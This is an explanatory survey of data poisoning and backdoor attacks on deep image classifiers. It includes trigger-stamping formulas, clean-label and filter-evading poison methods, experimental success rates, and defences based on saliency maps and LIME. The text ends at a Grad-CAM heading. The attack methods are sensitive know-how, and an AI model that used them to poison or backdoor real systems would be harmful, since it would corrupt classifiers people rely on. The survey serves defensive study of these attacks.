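# Data Poisoning of Deep Image Classifiers and the Use of LIME and Saliency Maps to Harden a Trained Network

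## How poisoning the training data differs from attacking a finished classifier

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the network trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. Poisoning an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, may lower its overall accuracy, make it misclassify one chosen picture, or give it a *backdoor*, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a *trigger*, such as a small patch or a faint overlay. Security researchers distinguish poisoning from *evasion*, in which the attacker changes an input to a finished network, whose weights stay fixed, so that the network misclassifies it.

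People who train classifiers on pictures from the web, or who buy a network that someone else trained, may discover the poisoning only after training. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to *harden* a trained network by screening its inputs, cleaning its data and retraining it, or altering its weights. Some proposals rely on explanation methods. A *saliency map* scores each pixel or region of a picture by its influence on the network's output. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, repeatedly hides parts of a picture and fits a linear model to the network's outputs. Researchers hope that if a sticker caused the network to classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the explanation will highlight the sticker, but whether it can depends on what the attacker changed and when.

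### The classifier and its training loss

A convolutional network slides small filters across a picture. Each filter responds to a local pattern such as an edge, later layers combine the responses into larger patterns, and the last layer produces one score per class. The weights, often millions of numbers, written θ as a group, fix what every filter and layer computes. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, use the standard notation: f(x; θ) is the list of class scores for a picture x, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. The loss ℓ is a number that grows as the scores move away from the correct label y. Training looks for the weights that make the total loss over the training set D as small as possible:

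θ = argmin over θ of Σ ℓ(f(x; θ), y), summed over all pairs (x, y) in D

That sum contains no information about where a picture came from, so a mislabelled picture from a stranger affects the weights by the same rule as a correctly labelled one the trainer took.

### The two attacks as formulas

An evader takes θ as it stands and searches for a small change δ to one picture that raises the loss:

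maximise ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y) over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The limit ε keeps the change small enough that a person still sees the original class. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats this search as the inner part of a larger problem, in which the trainer picks weights that minimize the worst-case loss. An evader who has the weights can follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, while one who lacks them can send images to the network and observe its outputs. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

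For a poisoner the weights are still open. The poisoner chooses a set P of training examples, the victim trains on D and P together, and the attack succeeds if the weights that come out are bad ones:

maximise L(V; θ(P)) over P,
where θ(P) = argmin over θ of L(D ∪ P; θ)

Here L is the total loss over a set of pictures, and V is a set of clean pictures that the attacker wants the classifier to get wrong. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, uses this formulation and limits P to manipulations the attacker can make, such as pixel changes below some size. The problem has two levels because the attacker's objective depends on the result of a minimisation that someone else carries out.

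That takes a lot of computation. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, describe the usual loop: train to a minimum, adjust the poisons in the direction that worsens the loss on V, train again, and stop when the loss on V settles. Each adjustment requires an estimate of how the finished weights would shift if a poison shifted. Calculating this exactly involves the second derivative of the training loss for every pair of weights, a table of 10¹⁴ entries for a network with ten million weights. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) states that most poisoning attacks require a solution to this two-level problem. Attacks that optimise their poisons do have to solve it, at least approximately, but an attacker who wants a backdoor can skip the optimisation by choosing a pattern by hand, pasting it onto some pictures and relabelling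 them.

### What each attacker needs, and what the attack leaves behind

| | Evasion | Data poisoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the attacker must control | The input at test time | Some training images and perhaps their labels; for a backdoor, the test input as well |
| When the attacker interferes | After training | Before or during training |
| When the errors appear | As soon as the altered input arrives | After deployment, and for a backdoor only when the trigger appears |
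| How long the harm lasts | As long as the altered input stays in use | Until someone retrains or repairs the network |
| What a defender can inspect | The input and the network's response to it | The training images, the weights and, for a backdoor, the input |

Evasion requires much less access than poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues report that the face-recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020, by people who wore masks or submitted deepfakes or pictures of someone else. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because it requires control over the training process, and their documented cases concern systems that kept learning from outside submissions: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal. Cinà and colleagues add a case with images, in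 which extremists submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels under the tag "Jewish baby strollers" to poison Google's image search. The NIST taxonomy also warns that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on. A training run on pictures from the open web is therefore much easier to poison than a single run on a private archive.

How much a defender can inspect depends on who trained the network. Cinà and colleagues distinguish victims who train from scratch on collected pictures, victims who download a network and fine-tune it (train it further on new data), and victims who outsource the training to another firm. In the last case, the victim may never see the training pictures. An evasion attack changes neither the training set nor the weights, so inspecting them won't reveal it, whoever did the training.

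Poisoning changes the network's weights, so deleting the bad pictures after training does not undo the harm. Zhao and colleagues note that for one family of clean-label attacks on fine-tuned networks, later training on new clean data gradually wears the effect away, but other attackers have designed backdoors to survive fine-tuning of the last few layers. Evasion attacks can also affect more than one picture. Researchers have found "universal" perturbations, single small changes that cause errors on most pictures, and black and white stickers that mislead classifiers when placed on a real road sign. These attacks leave the network itself unchanged, and removing the stickers ends the road sign attack.

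### Three aims of poisoning

The NIST taxonomy divides data poisoning by aim into availability, targeted and backdoor attacks. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses only two categories, indiscriminate and targeted, and counts backdoor attacks as targeted. The NIST division is more useful for a defender because its three kinds of attack show up differently at test time.

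Some poisoning attacks aim to **lower overall accuracy**, the goal expressed by the two-level formula above. Cinà and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that separates stop signs from speed limits. The poisoned samples rotate the boundary between the two classes, so the classifier mistakes ordinary stop signs for speed limits. Anyone who monitors accuracy will usually notice the damage, and a customer who tests an outsourced network on delivery will reject it. Such attacks can also require many poisoned samples. In 2022 Cinà and colleagues considered it unclear whether they could significantly subvert deep networks in practice, because existing methods assumed that the attacker could perturb a high fraction of the training set.

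**Misclassify one chosen image.** Here the attacker wants the network to work for everybody else:

minimise L(V; θ(P)) + L(T; θ(P)) over P

The set T contains the target picture, paired with the wrong label the attacker wants for it. The first term maintains accuracy on ordinary pictures, and the second pushes the network to misclassify the target. In the street-sign illustration, the boundary hardly moves, except that one particular stop sign ends up on the speed-limit side. An attacker who controls the labels can do this easily with several poisoned examples that have the wrong label, so research has concentrated on the *clean-label poison*, a poisoned training image whose label looks correct to a person. The target picture that later reaches the network is an ordinary photograph, so inspecting its pixels will not reveal any tampering.

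**Installing a backdoor** uses the same formula, except that T now contains many pictures that carry the trigger, each paired with the class the attacker has chosen. The attacker can then cause errors on demand, including on pictures that may not exist yet when the data is poisoned.

### Why a backdoor needs both a poisoned training set and an altered input

To poison a picture x with a patch, the attacker stamps it:

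x′ = (1 − M)x + MΔ

Δ is the pattern and M is the mask, a grid the same size as the picture, and multiplication is pixel by pixel. The pattern replaces the picture where M is 1 and leaves it unchanged where M is 0. For a 3-by-3 patch on a 32-by-32 picture, M is 1 at nine of 1,024 positions, less than one per cent of the area. Values between 0 and 1 give a faint overlay. If M is 0.2 everywhere, each pixel is 80 per cent picture and 20 per cent pattern. Guo and colleagues write separate formulas for the patch and the overlay, but one formula covers both if M can take fractional values.

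The attacker then gives each stamped picture the target label t, and the victim's training loss becomes the sum of two parts:

Σ ℓ(f(x; θ), y) over clean pictures + Σ ℓ(f(x′; θ), t) over stamped pictures

Training can make both parts of the loss small only if the weights respond to the pattern and let it override the rest of the picture. If the attacker stamped pictures only at test time, the network would not have learned to connect the pattern with t, and the patch would be a small blemish. If the attacker poisoned the training set but never stamped a picture at test time, the network would go on classifying ordinary pictures correctly, because the first part of the loss rewards that. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

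In a clean-label backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger to pictures that already belong to class t, so no label looks wrong, but the attacker typically needs to alter more pictures. The trigger used at test time can be a physical object, such as a pair of sunglasses for a face-recognition network. An attacker who trains the network, as an outside supplier might, can also plant a backdoor by changing the training code.

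### An example with two features

Suppose a classifier separates stop signs from speed-limit signs using two features. *Shape* runs from 1 for a clear octagon to −1 for a clear circle. *Sticker* is 1 if the sign has a yellow sticker and 0 otherwise. The score is a × shape + b × sticker, where a and b are learned weights, and a positive score means "stop sign". The training set has 50 clear octagons with label +1 and 50 clear circles with label −1, and none of them has a sticker. The trainer minimises the squared difference between score and label, summed over the 100 pictures, plus a penalty of 2(a² + b²) that discourages large weights.

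On this clean data, the minimum is at a = 0.98 and b = 0. No training picture has a sticker, so the sticker weight b cannot reduce the error, and the penalty keeps it at zero.

A stop sign half hidden by a branch might have shape 0.2. Its score is 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.20, so the classifier still labels it a stop sign. An evader who can shift the shape by up to 0.3 can lower it to −0.1, which lowers the score to −0.10 and changes the answer to "speed limit". The attack moves the input across the boundary, which stays at shape 0. Adding a sticker would not change the score, since b is zero, and a clear octagon at shape 1 is too far from the boundary for this evader to change its label. *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation* (2020) describes the same attack for linear classifiers in general, where the evader picks the shift within the size limit that raises the loss most.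 Real pictures have far more than two values to change. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528, and changes too faint to see in any one of them can add up to a large shift in the score.

A poisoner works earlier, putting yellow stickers on a few of the 50 octagons in the training set and changing their labels to "speed limit". The other pictures stay as they were. Solving the same minimisation again gives these weights and scores:

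| Poisoned images out of 100 | Weight on shape (a) | Weight on sticker (b) | Score of a clear stop sign | Score of the same sign with a sticker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.97 | −0.66 | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.96 | −0.98 | 0.96 | −0.02 |
| 5 | 0.95 | −1.39 | 0.95 | −0.44 |
| 10 | 0.94 | −1.62 | 0.94 | −0.68 |

The training procedure could fit the relabelled octagons by lowering the weight on shape, but that would worsen the fit on 90 or more clean pictures. A large negative weight on the sticker doesn't affect those pictures, because none of them has a sticker. Its only downside is a larger penalty, and with two poisoned pictures the improvement in fit already outweighs that by enough to flip the answer. With ten, a stickered sign would need a shape value above 1.7 to be classified as a stop sign, and no sign has a value above 1. Every stickered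 sign is therefore classified as a speed-limit sign, while signs without a sticker get the same answer as before.

The example makes the attack easier by supplying "sticker" as a ready-made feature. A deep network has to form a detector for the trigger from pixels, and only experiments can show how much poison that takes. The example is realistic, though, in that the classifier learns the trigger as it would any useful feature. If the highway authority really had marked its speed limit signs with yellow stickers, a heavy weight on the sticker feature would be correct. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data.

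### How researchers measure an attack

The *poison rate* is the share of training images that the attacker controls, which is 10 per cent in the last row of the table. Guo and colleagues also compute it for each class, and the two rates can differ widely when the poisoned images are concentrated in one class, as they are in clean-label backdoor attacks. For example, if a dataset has ten classes of 1,000 images each and the attacker poisons 500 images in one class, the overall rate is 5 per cent, but the rate within that class is 50 per cent.

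*Clean accuracy* is accuracy on ordinary, unattacked test images. The *attack success rate* is the share of attacked inputs that the network classifies as the attacker wants. A good backdoor has a high attack success rate and leaves clean accuracy close to that of an unpoisoned network, as in the lower rows of the table. In the row with one poisoned picture, the sticker flips only stop signs whose shape is below about 0.68, so the attack success rate would depend on how clearly the test signs show.

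Definitions of the attack success rate vary a little. Guo and colleagues leave out test pictures that already belong to the target class, while the formula in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) averages over the whole test set. Under that formula, with ten classes of equal size, a trigger that does nothing would score close to 10 per cent, because an accurate network already puts the target class's own pictures in that class. This hardly matters for an attack that succeeds 99 per cent of the time, but it matters more when someone reports that a defence has brought the rate down to 10 per cent.

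### Where a defender can act once the network exists

A defender of a finished network can still act in three places: the inputs, the data and the weights. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) divides defences in nearly the same way, separating "data-level" defences, which cover training data and test data, from model-level ones. Five of the six families of defence that Cinà and colleagues list fit into these places. The sixth, robust training, changes the training procedure, so it cannot help a finished network unless the owner retrains it from scratch.

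A defender can screen each picture before the network classifies it, and either reject suspicious pictures or try to remove the trigger. This requires no access to the training set, and some methods need only the network's outputs. Screening must be fast because it runs on every picture, and it must raise few false alarms. If one picture in a thousand carries a trigger, and a detector is right 95 per cent of the time on both triggered and clean pictures, it will raise about 50 false alarms for every trigger it catches. Screening may detect a backdoor trigger because the trigger is in the picture, but it can't detect a targeted poisoning attack that makes the network misclassify an unaltered photograph.

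A defender who works on the data searches the training set for poisoned images, removes them and retrains the network. In principle this works against all three aims, since every poisoned image was in the training set at some point. But the defender must still have that set, and an outside supplier may never have provided it.

Finally, the defender can work on the network's weights by checking whether they contain a backdoor, trying to reconstruct the trigger, pruning neurons that stay inactive on clean pictures, or fine-tuning. Most of these methods require access to the network's internals and some pictures that the defender can trust. Guo and colleagues set two criteria for any repair: the attack success rate should fall close to zero, and clean accuracy should stay about the same. In the two-feature classifier, setting b to zero can meet both criteria. A deep network is harder to repair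 because it has no single weight for "sticker", and its response to a trigger may be spread over many layers and involve weights that are also used to recognize the ordinary classes.

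## What poisoning experiments on image classifiers have shown

Since 2017, researchers have measured how many poisoned images it takes to give a deep network a backdoor or make it misclassify an image that has no trigger. The number has ranged from one image to a tenth of the training set. Much of this variation comes from how the victim trains the network and which image the attacker targets.

### Backdoors with a visible patch

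Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, ran the first backdoor experiments on image classifiers. They acted as a dishonest firm hired to train a customer's network. The customer chooses the architecture and tests the trained network on held-out images, so the backdoor must fit within that architecture without reducing accuracy on clean images. They began with MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every clean image. They trained a separate network for each of the 90 possible changes from one digit to another. With the single-pixel trigger, the attack failed on at most 0.09 per cent of triggered digits, and the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. The attack still worked when triggered copies made up 10 per cent of the training set.

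The second network that Gu and colleagues attacked finds and classifies road signs in photographs taken from a car. Its training set had 8,612 pictures of American signs in three groups: stop, speed limit and warning. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. Depending on the trigger, the network classified 90.3 to 94.2 per cent of triggered stop signs as speed limits. Its average accuracy on signs without a trigger was 87.1 to 90.2 per cent, compared with 90.0 per cent for a network trained on unpoisoned data. With the bomb trigger, though, accuracy on ordinary speed limit signs fell from 88.3 to 76.3 per cent. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified the photograph as a speed limit with 95 per cent confidence. They tested only one sign this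 way, so the result does not show how often the attack would work at other distances, at other angles or in other light.

Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters in the digit networks that responded specifically to the trigger. The sign networks had no such filters, but three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was in the picture. These neurons kept responding to the trigger after the researchers retrained the later layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The retrained network correctly classified 74.9 per cent of ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6 per cent of signs with the trigger, while a network without the backdoor correctly classified 70.2 per cent of the signs with the trigger. To widen the gap between the two networks on triggered signs to 25 points, the researchers had to strengthen the trigger neurons by editing the weights,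 and an attacker who only contributes pictures cannot do that.

Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, assumed an outside attacker, who has less power than a dishonest trainer. This attacker can change between 0.5 and 2 per cent of the training pictures and their labels, but does not know which network the victim uses. The victim uses transfer learning, fine-tuning only the last layers of a pretrained network. They trained 11,120 backdoored networks across four architectures and three datasets, varying the poison rate and the trigger's size, position and colour.

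The trigger's size mattered more than the poison rate. In one setting, with a black square in the bottom right corner and 1 per cent poison, widening the square from 6 to 8 per cent of the picture's width raised the attack success rate on a ResNet from 40 to more than 90 per cent. Even the larger square covers less than 1 per cent of the picture's area. No trigger position or colour was best in every setting. Small triggers worked better in the corners than in the middle, where they overlap the subject, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and less carefully centred pictures, triggers in the corners mostly failed and triggers in the middle worked. A black square in the corner of an MNIST image did little because the background is already black. AlexNet, an older architecture, resisted the attack almost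 completely when the victim retrained only its last layer, and Abad and colleagues are not sure why.

More recent experiments have needed far less poison than the 10 per cent of 2017. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, October 2026) compared ten backdoor attacks on four datasets. On CIFAR-10, a patch on 0.3 per cent of the training pictures, about 150 of 50,000, gave an attack success rate of 100 per cent, and clean accuracy was 94.7 per cent, the same as for an unpoisoned network. At the same poison rate, the attack succeeded on 94 per cent of triggered pictures from TinyImageNet and 87 per cent from Imagenette, which has larger images. A simple patch therefore remains a strong attack, and its main weakness is that people can see it.

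### Triggers that are hard to see

In *Are You Tampering With My Data?*, Alberti, Pondenkandath and colleagues (2018) used a single pixel as the trigger. They set the blue value of one pixel, at a fixed position, to zero in every training picture of one class, such as airplanes, and left the labels correct. The network could then use the pixel as evidence for "airplane". At test time they altered the same pixel in pictures of another class. On CIFAR-10, five of their six networks misclassified between 60.7 and 90.1 per cent of those pictures, compared with 2.6 to 28.7 per cent for the same architectures trained on clean data. The sixth, a ResNet-18 that was poorly matched to such small images, misclassified 42.4 per cent, compared with 23.8 per cent when trained on clean data. Results on photographs of house numbers were similar or stronger.

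The attack changes only one pixel per picture, but it alters every picture of one class, which in CIFAR-10 is 10 per cent of the training set. The reported figures count every wrong answer, so they are not quite attack success rates. The poisoned networks also relied on the pixel so heavily that they could fail to recognize the tampered class without it. Alberti and colleagues had altered the validation pictures too, which kept accuracy during training at a normal level, but a defender with test pictures from another source would probably notice the failure. They report that JPEG compression could erase the pixel, that a median filter easily removes it, and that preliminary trials on larger pictures suggested a need for more altered pixels. They thought a map of the regions that most influence the network might expose the pixel, unless the attacker hid it in the middle of the object, but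 they did not test this.

Other attacks spread a faint change over the whole picture. Blend mixes in a second image, WaNet warps the picture slightly, and BppAttack reduces the number of colour levels. Their success depends heavily on how the victim trains the network and on its architecture. With 2 per cent poison, WaNet reached an attack success rate of at most 59 per cent in the transfer-learning experiments of Abad and colleagues, where a plain patch reached 99 per cent. Tajalli and colleagues, who ran each attack in the setting its inventors intended, measured 95.3 per cent for WaNet on CIFAR-10 with the same poison rate. The most likely reason for the gap is the difference in training, since Abad and colleagues also found that backdoors are easier to implant when the victim trains more of the network. At 5 per cent poison, WaNet succeeded on 98.5 per cent of triggered pictures with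 a ResNet-18 but on only 22.1 per cent with a small vision transformer, and the same change of architecture reduced BppAttack's success rate from 99.8 to 3.5 per cent.

A trigger that people can't see may still leave clear traces elsewhere. Tajalli and colleagues looked for traces in three places:

- in the **input**, how much the trigger changes the picture;
- in the **features**, the network's internal representations, whether triggered pictures form a cluster of their own;
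- in the **parameters**, whether a few channels of the network carry the backdoor.

BppAttack left the smallest trace in the input. Adap-Patch, designed to make triggered pictures blend in with normal ones inside the network, left the smallest in the features, and Grond, a clean-label attack, left the smallest in the parameters. Attacks with small traces in the input tended to have slightly larger ones in the parameters, with a rank correlation of −0.28 within datasets. Grond was the most evenly hidden across the three places, but where it was hidden least well it still ranked near the 42nd percentile, close to an average attack.

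An attack that fails to implant a working backdoor also leaves few traces, which makes these rankings harder to interpret. At a poisoning rate of 0.3 per cent, Adap-Patch had an attack success rate of 92.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 but below 3 per cent on the other three datasets. When Tajalli and colleagues excluded every network with an attack success rate below 80 per cent, the same three attacks came first, although Adap-Patch and Grond each had only one network left. The general finding that a fainter trigger does not by itself make the backdoor harder to find inside the network is better supported than the ranking.

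The pattern can also be more visible in the test pictures than in the training pictures. Narcissus, another clean-label attack, changed CIFAR-10 pixels by at most about 6 per cent of the brightness range in the poisoned training pictures and about 19 per cent in the triggered test pictures. Someone screening inputs to the finished network would therefore be looking for a stronger pattern than someone auditing the training set.

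### Attacks that leave the test picture unaltered

In 2018 Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, attacked single pictures that they never touched. Suppose the target is a photograph of a fish, and the attacker wants the network to call it a dog. The attacker starts from a real dog photograph b and looks for a poison p that still resembles b to a person but resembles the target to the network:

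p = argmin over x of ‖g(x) − g(x_T)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here x_T is the target and g(x) is the features that the network computes just before its last layer. The first term makes the poison's features similar to those of the fish, and the second, with weight β, keeps its pixels close to the dog photograph. A careful human labeller will call the poison a dog. When the network learns that label, the boundary between the classes shifts to put both the poison and the nearby fish on the dog side.

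Under transfer learning, one such poison image was enough for the attack to succeed. The victim retrained only the last layer of InceptionV3, a ready-made network, on 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish. Shafahi and colleagues ran the attack 1,099 times, each with a different target. It always succeeded, and clean accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 points from 99.5 per cent. An earlier attack on the same task had succeeded 57 per cent of the time. Shafahi and colleagues explain that the conditions were favourable because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 pictures to fit, so it could fit all of them exactly, including the poison. They note that a 100 per cent success rate is not generally possible in transfer learning.

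When Shafahi and colleagues retrained every layer of a small AlexNet on CIFAR-10, a single poison failed. The earlier layers changed so that the poison's features moved back among those of its own class, while the target's stayed where they were. The final decision boundary barely rotated, whereas it had rotated by 23 degrees on average in the transfer-learning experiments. They then used about 50 poisons, or 0.1 per cent of the training set, made from different photographs, and overlaid the target on each at 30 per cent opacity. This made the network classify a bird as a dog in about 60 per cent of trials. When the aim was to have airplanes classified as frogs, the attack worked for 53 per cent of randomly chosen airplanes and 70 per cent of those that the clean network had classified with the least confidence.

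Whether an airplane picture is typical or unusual has turned out to matter a great deal to an attack's success. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a newer attack called gradient matching, which needs no copy of the target in the poisons. They poisoned 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 and attacked 100 airplane pictures, aiming each at all nine other classes, with eight trials for each combination of picture and class. The average success rate was 78.94 per cent, but results varied widely between combinations. The attack succeeded in all eight trials for 58.67 per cent of them, and in fewer than 40 per cent of trials for 17.44 per cent.

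Xu and colleagues could predict much of the variation in attack success between test pictures without running an attack. They trained 100 clean networks and recorded how often the networks labelled each test picture correctly throughout training. The attack succeeded 47.28 per cent of the time on the 50 airplanes with the best record and 93.83 per cent of the time on the 50 with the worst. A network's confidence at the end of training could not replace the full record. In one comparison, two groups of pictures both had final confidence above 99.8 per cent, yet the attack succeeded about 47 per cent of the time on one and 90 per cent on the other.

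Clean networks already misclassified some of the easy targets. They labelled one car correctly in under 3 per cent of readings, and in 1,135 of 9,000 pairs of picture and wrong class, the clean network already gave the answer the attacker wanted. Xu and colleagues removed those pairs before comparing wrong classes with one another. The record separated dog pictures well only at poison rates below 1 per cent, since at 1 per cent nearly all of them were easy to attack. On TinyImageNet the pattern did not hold, and in one test the pictures with the worst record were the hardest to poison. Xu and colleagues attribute this to networks that had not fitted the data well, with only 500 training pictures per class.

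Yang, Miller and Kesidis (June 2026) widened the target from one picture to a whole category in *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. The attacker adds pictures of something the classifier has no label for and gives them the label of a known class. An access-control system could learn this way to treat a type of intruder as staff. To simulate the attack, Yang and colleagues removed one of CIFAR-10's ten classes from the list of labels and relabelled all its training pictures as one of the other nine. Over all 90 pairings of hidden class and assigned label, the networks put 93.4 per cent of new pictures from the hidden class into the attacker's class. Clean accuracy was 93.0 per cent, compared with 93.5 per cent for clean networks. On ten classes from TinyImageNet, the attack succeeded 77.2 per cent of the time, and clean accuracy was 72.6 per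 cent, compared with 74.0 per cent for clean networks.

Ordinary tests would miss this, because a test set for nine classes contains no pictures of the tenth. Two established backdoor detectors, which look for signs of a trigger, scored only 0.60 and 0.58 on CIFAR-10, where 1 is perfect, while a detector that Yang and colleagues designed to detect this attack scored 0.89. The attack is easier to spot in the training set, where a person would notice a truck labelled "bird". It also used a tenth of the training pictures, and some of its success may not depend on the poison, since a network trained without trucks may call many of them cars anyway.

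### Poisons that pass data filters

One defence against these attacks is to discard training examples that look unusual, which security researchers call data sanitization. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested this defence against an *adaptive attacker*, one who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Of the five filters they tried, some discard examples far from the average of their class, and others discard examples that are far from their nearest neighbours or that the trained model fits badly. Every existing attack they tested failed against these filters.

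Koh and colleagues' attack placed poisoned examples close together, so that filters looking for examples with no close neighbours would not flag them. They proved that this clustering does not weaken the attack against the usual kinds of two-class linear model, because any result that many different poisons can achieve is also possible with copies of just two, one per class. Filters that measure the distance to a class average are harder to fool this way, since a few poisons hardly move the average. To evade these filters, the attacker searches for the most harmful poison within the permitted distance.

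Koh and colleagues raised the error on a dogs-and-fish task from 1 to 8 per cent with 3 per cent poison, even though the defender discarded the most unusual 5 per cent of each class. The attack had almost no effect on a task that separates the digits 1 and 7. The classifiers were linear, and the inputs for dogs and fish were neural-network features that the attacker could set to any value. Because nobody had to produce a photograph with those features, the experiment demonstrates a weakness in the filters rather than an attack on a deep network. The attacker also knew the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure. Even so, a serious test of a defence has to include attackers who try to evade it.

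### From laboratory data to collected data

In all these experiments, the researchers put the poison into the dataset themselves. Shafahi and colleagues suggested that an attacker could leave poisoned images online for a data-collecting program to pick up, but they did not try it. In the best-known work on that step, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2024), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues calculated that 60 dollars would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images from the web. This is possible because the publishers of such collections distribute lists of web addresses, and anyone can buy an address whose owner has let it lapse. But 0.01 per cent is a thirtieth of the lowest poison rate that Tajalli and colleagues tested, and the largest training set in the main experiments above, TinyImageNet, has only 100,000 images.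 These experiments therefore do not show what 40,000 poisoned images would do among 400 million.

Attacks differ greatly in how much the attacker must know. Xu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the training data, the architecture and the training method, and they note that targeted attacks are much less effective when the attacker has to prepare the poisons on a substitute network. A patch backdoor requires none of this knowledge, but in its usual form it does require wrong labels, so it is better suited to datasets whose labels come from the uploader than to datasets that people label by eye. Resizing and compression during collection can also destroy a delicate poison such as the altered pixel.

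There is even less evidence from real incidents. Only one of the incidents described earlier involved images. Extremists tagged pictures of portable ovens as baby strollers, and their target was a search engine. In the road-sign experiment, where a Post-it note served as the trigger, the researchers poisoned their own network. The experiments establish that modest amounts of poison can control a deep classifier, but not how often anyone has done this to a classifier in use.

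### The attacks sorted by what the test picture contains

| Trigger at test time | Attack | Poison in the training set | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visible | Patch on road signs, with changed labels (Gu and colleagues) | Triggered copies of training pictures | 90.3–94.2% of triggered stop signs classified as speed limits |
| Visible | Patch on CIFAR-10, with changed labels (Tajalli and colleagues) | 0.3% | 100% attack success |
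| Faint or image-wide | One altered pixel, correct labels (Alberti and colleagues) | Every picture of one class, 10% of CIFAR-10 | 42.4–90.1% of altered pictures misclassified |
| Faint or image-wide | Slight warping, WaNet (Abad and colleagues; Tajalli and colleagues) | 2% | At most 59% under transfer learning; 95.3% on CIFAR-10 in its intended setting |
| None | One chosen picture, correct labels (Shafahi and colleagues) | 1 picture, or about 50 when all layers train | 100%, or about 60% |
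| None | One chosen picture, gradient matching (Xu and colleagues) | 1% | 78.94% on average for airplanes, with wide differences between pictures |
| None | Hidden class under a known label (Yang and colleagues) | All pictures of the hidden class | 93.4% on CIFAR-10 |
| None | Lower overall accuracy despite filters (Koh and colleagues) | 3% | Error up from 1% to 8% for a linear classifier on dogs and fish |

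## How LIME and saliency maps are computed, and which poisons they could reveal

An explanation method takes the score that a trained network gives one picture for one class and divides the credit for it among pixels or regions. Sarpong and Commey (2026) surveyed such methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and concluded that they all depend on assumptions, since the designer has to choose, for example, what it means for part of a picture to be absent. These choices affect which poisons a method could reveal. Gradient maps, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation send a signal backwards through the network to produce a saliency map, while LIME uses only the network's outputs.

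### Gradient maps

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear classifier. If the score for a class were S(x) = w·x + b, the size of each weight in w would tell us how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given picture x₀ a linear function approximates it:

S(x) ≈ w·x + b, where w = ∂S/∂x at x₀

Training already uses backpropagation to find the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. The same procedure, run down to the pixels, gives w in a single backward pass. A colour pixel has three values, so Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest of the three gradients:

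M(i, j) = max over colours k of |w(i, j, k)|

A pixel is bright in M if a small change to it would change the score a lot. M therefore measures sensitivity, which can differ from what the pixel contributed to the score. In the two-feature classifier with five poisoned pictures, the weights were 0.95 on shape and −1.39 on the sticker. The gradient is the same for every sign, so a gradient map ranks the sticker feature above shape even on a stop sign that has no sticker. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's value gives the contributions, which are 0.95 and 0 for a plain stop sign. For a stop sign with a sticker, they are 0.95 and −1.39, which add up to its score of −0.44.

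Gradient maps of clean pictures may not reveal backdoors in deep networks. Most convolutional networks pass each neuron's input through a ReLU, a function that turns negative values into zero. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) note in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that no gradient passes back through a ReLU whose input was negative. A neuron that responds only to the trigger is inactive on a clean picture, so no gradient flows through it.

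The gradient can also vanish when the trigger is present. In an example from Shrikumar and colleagues, a small network's output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. When both inputs are 1, the gradient for each is zero, although together they produced the output. Simonyan and colleagues take the gradient of the raw class score instead of the probability, which avoids such a plateau at the network's last step but not in earlier layers.

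### Grad-CAM

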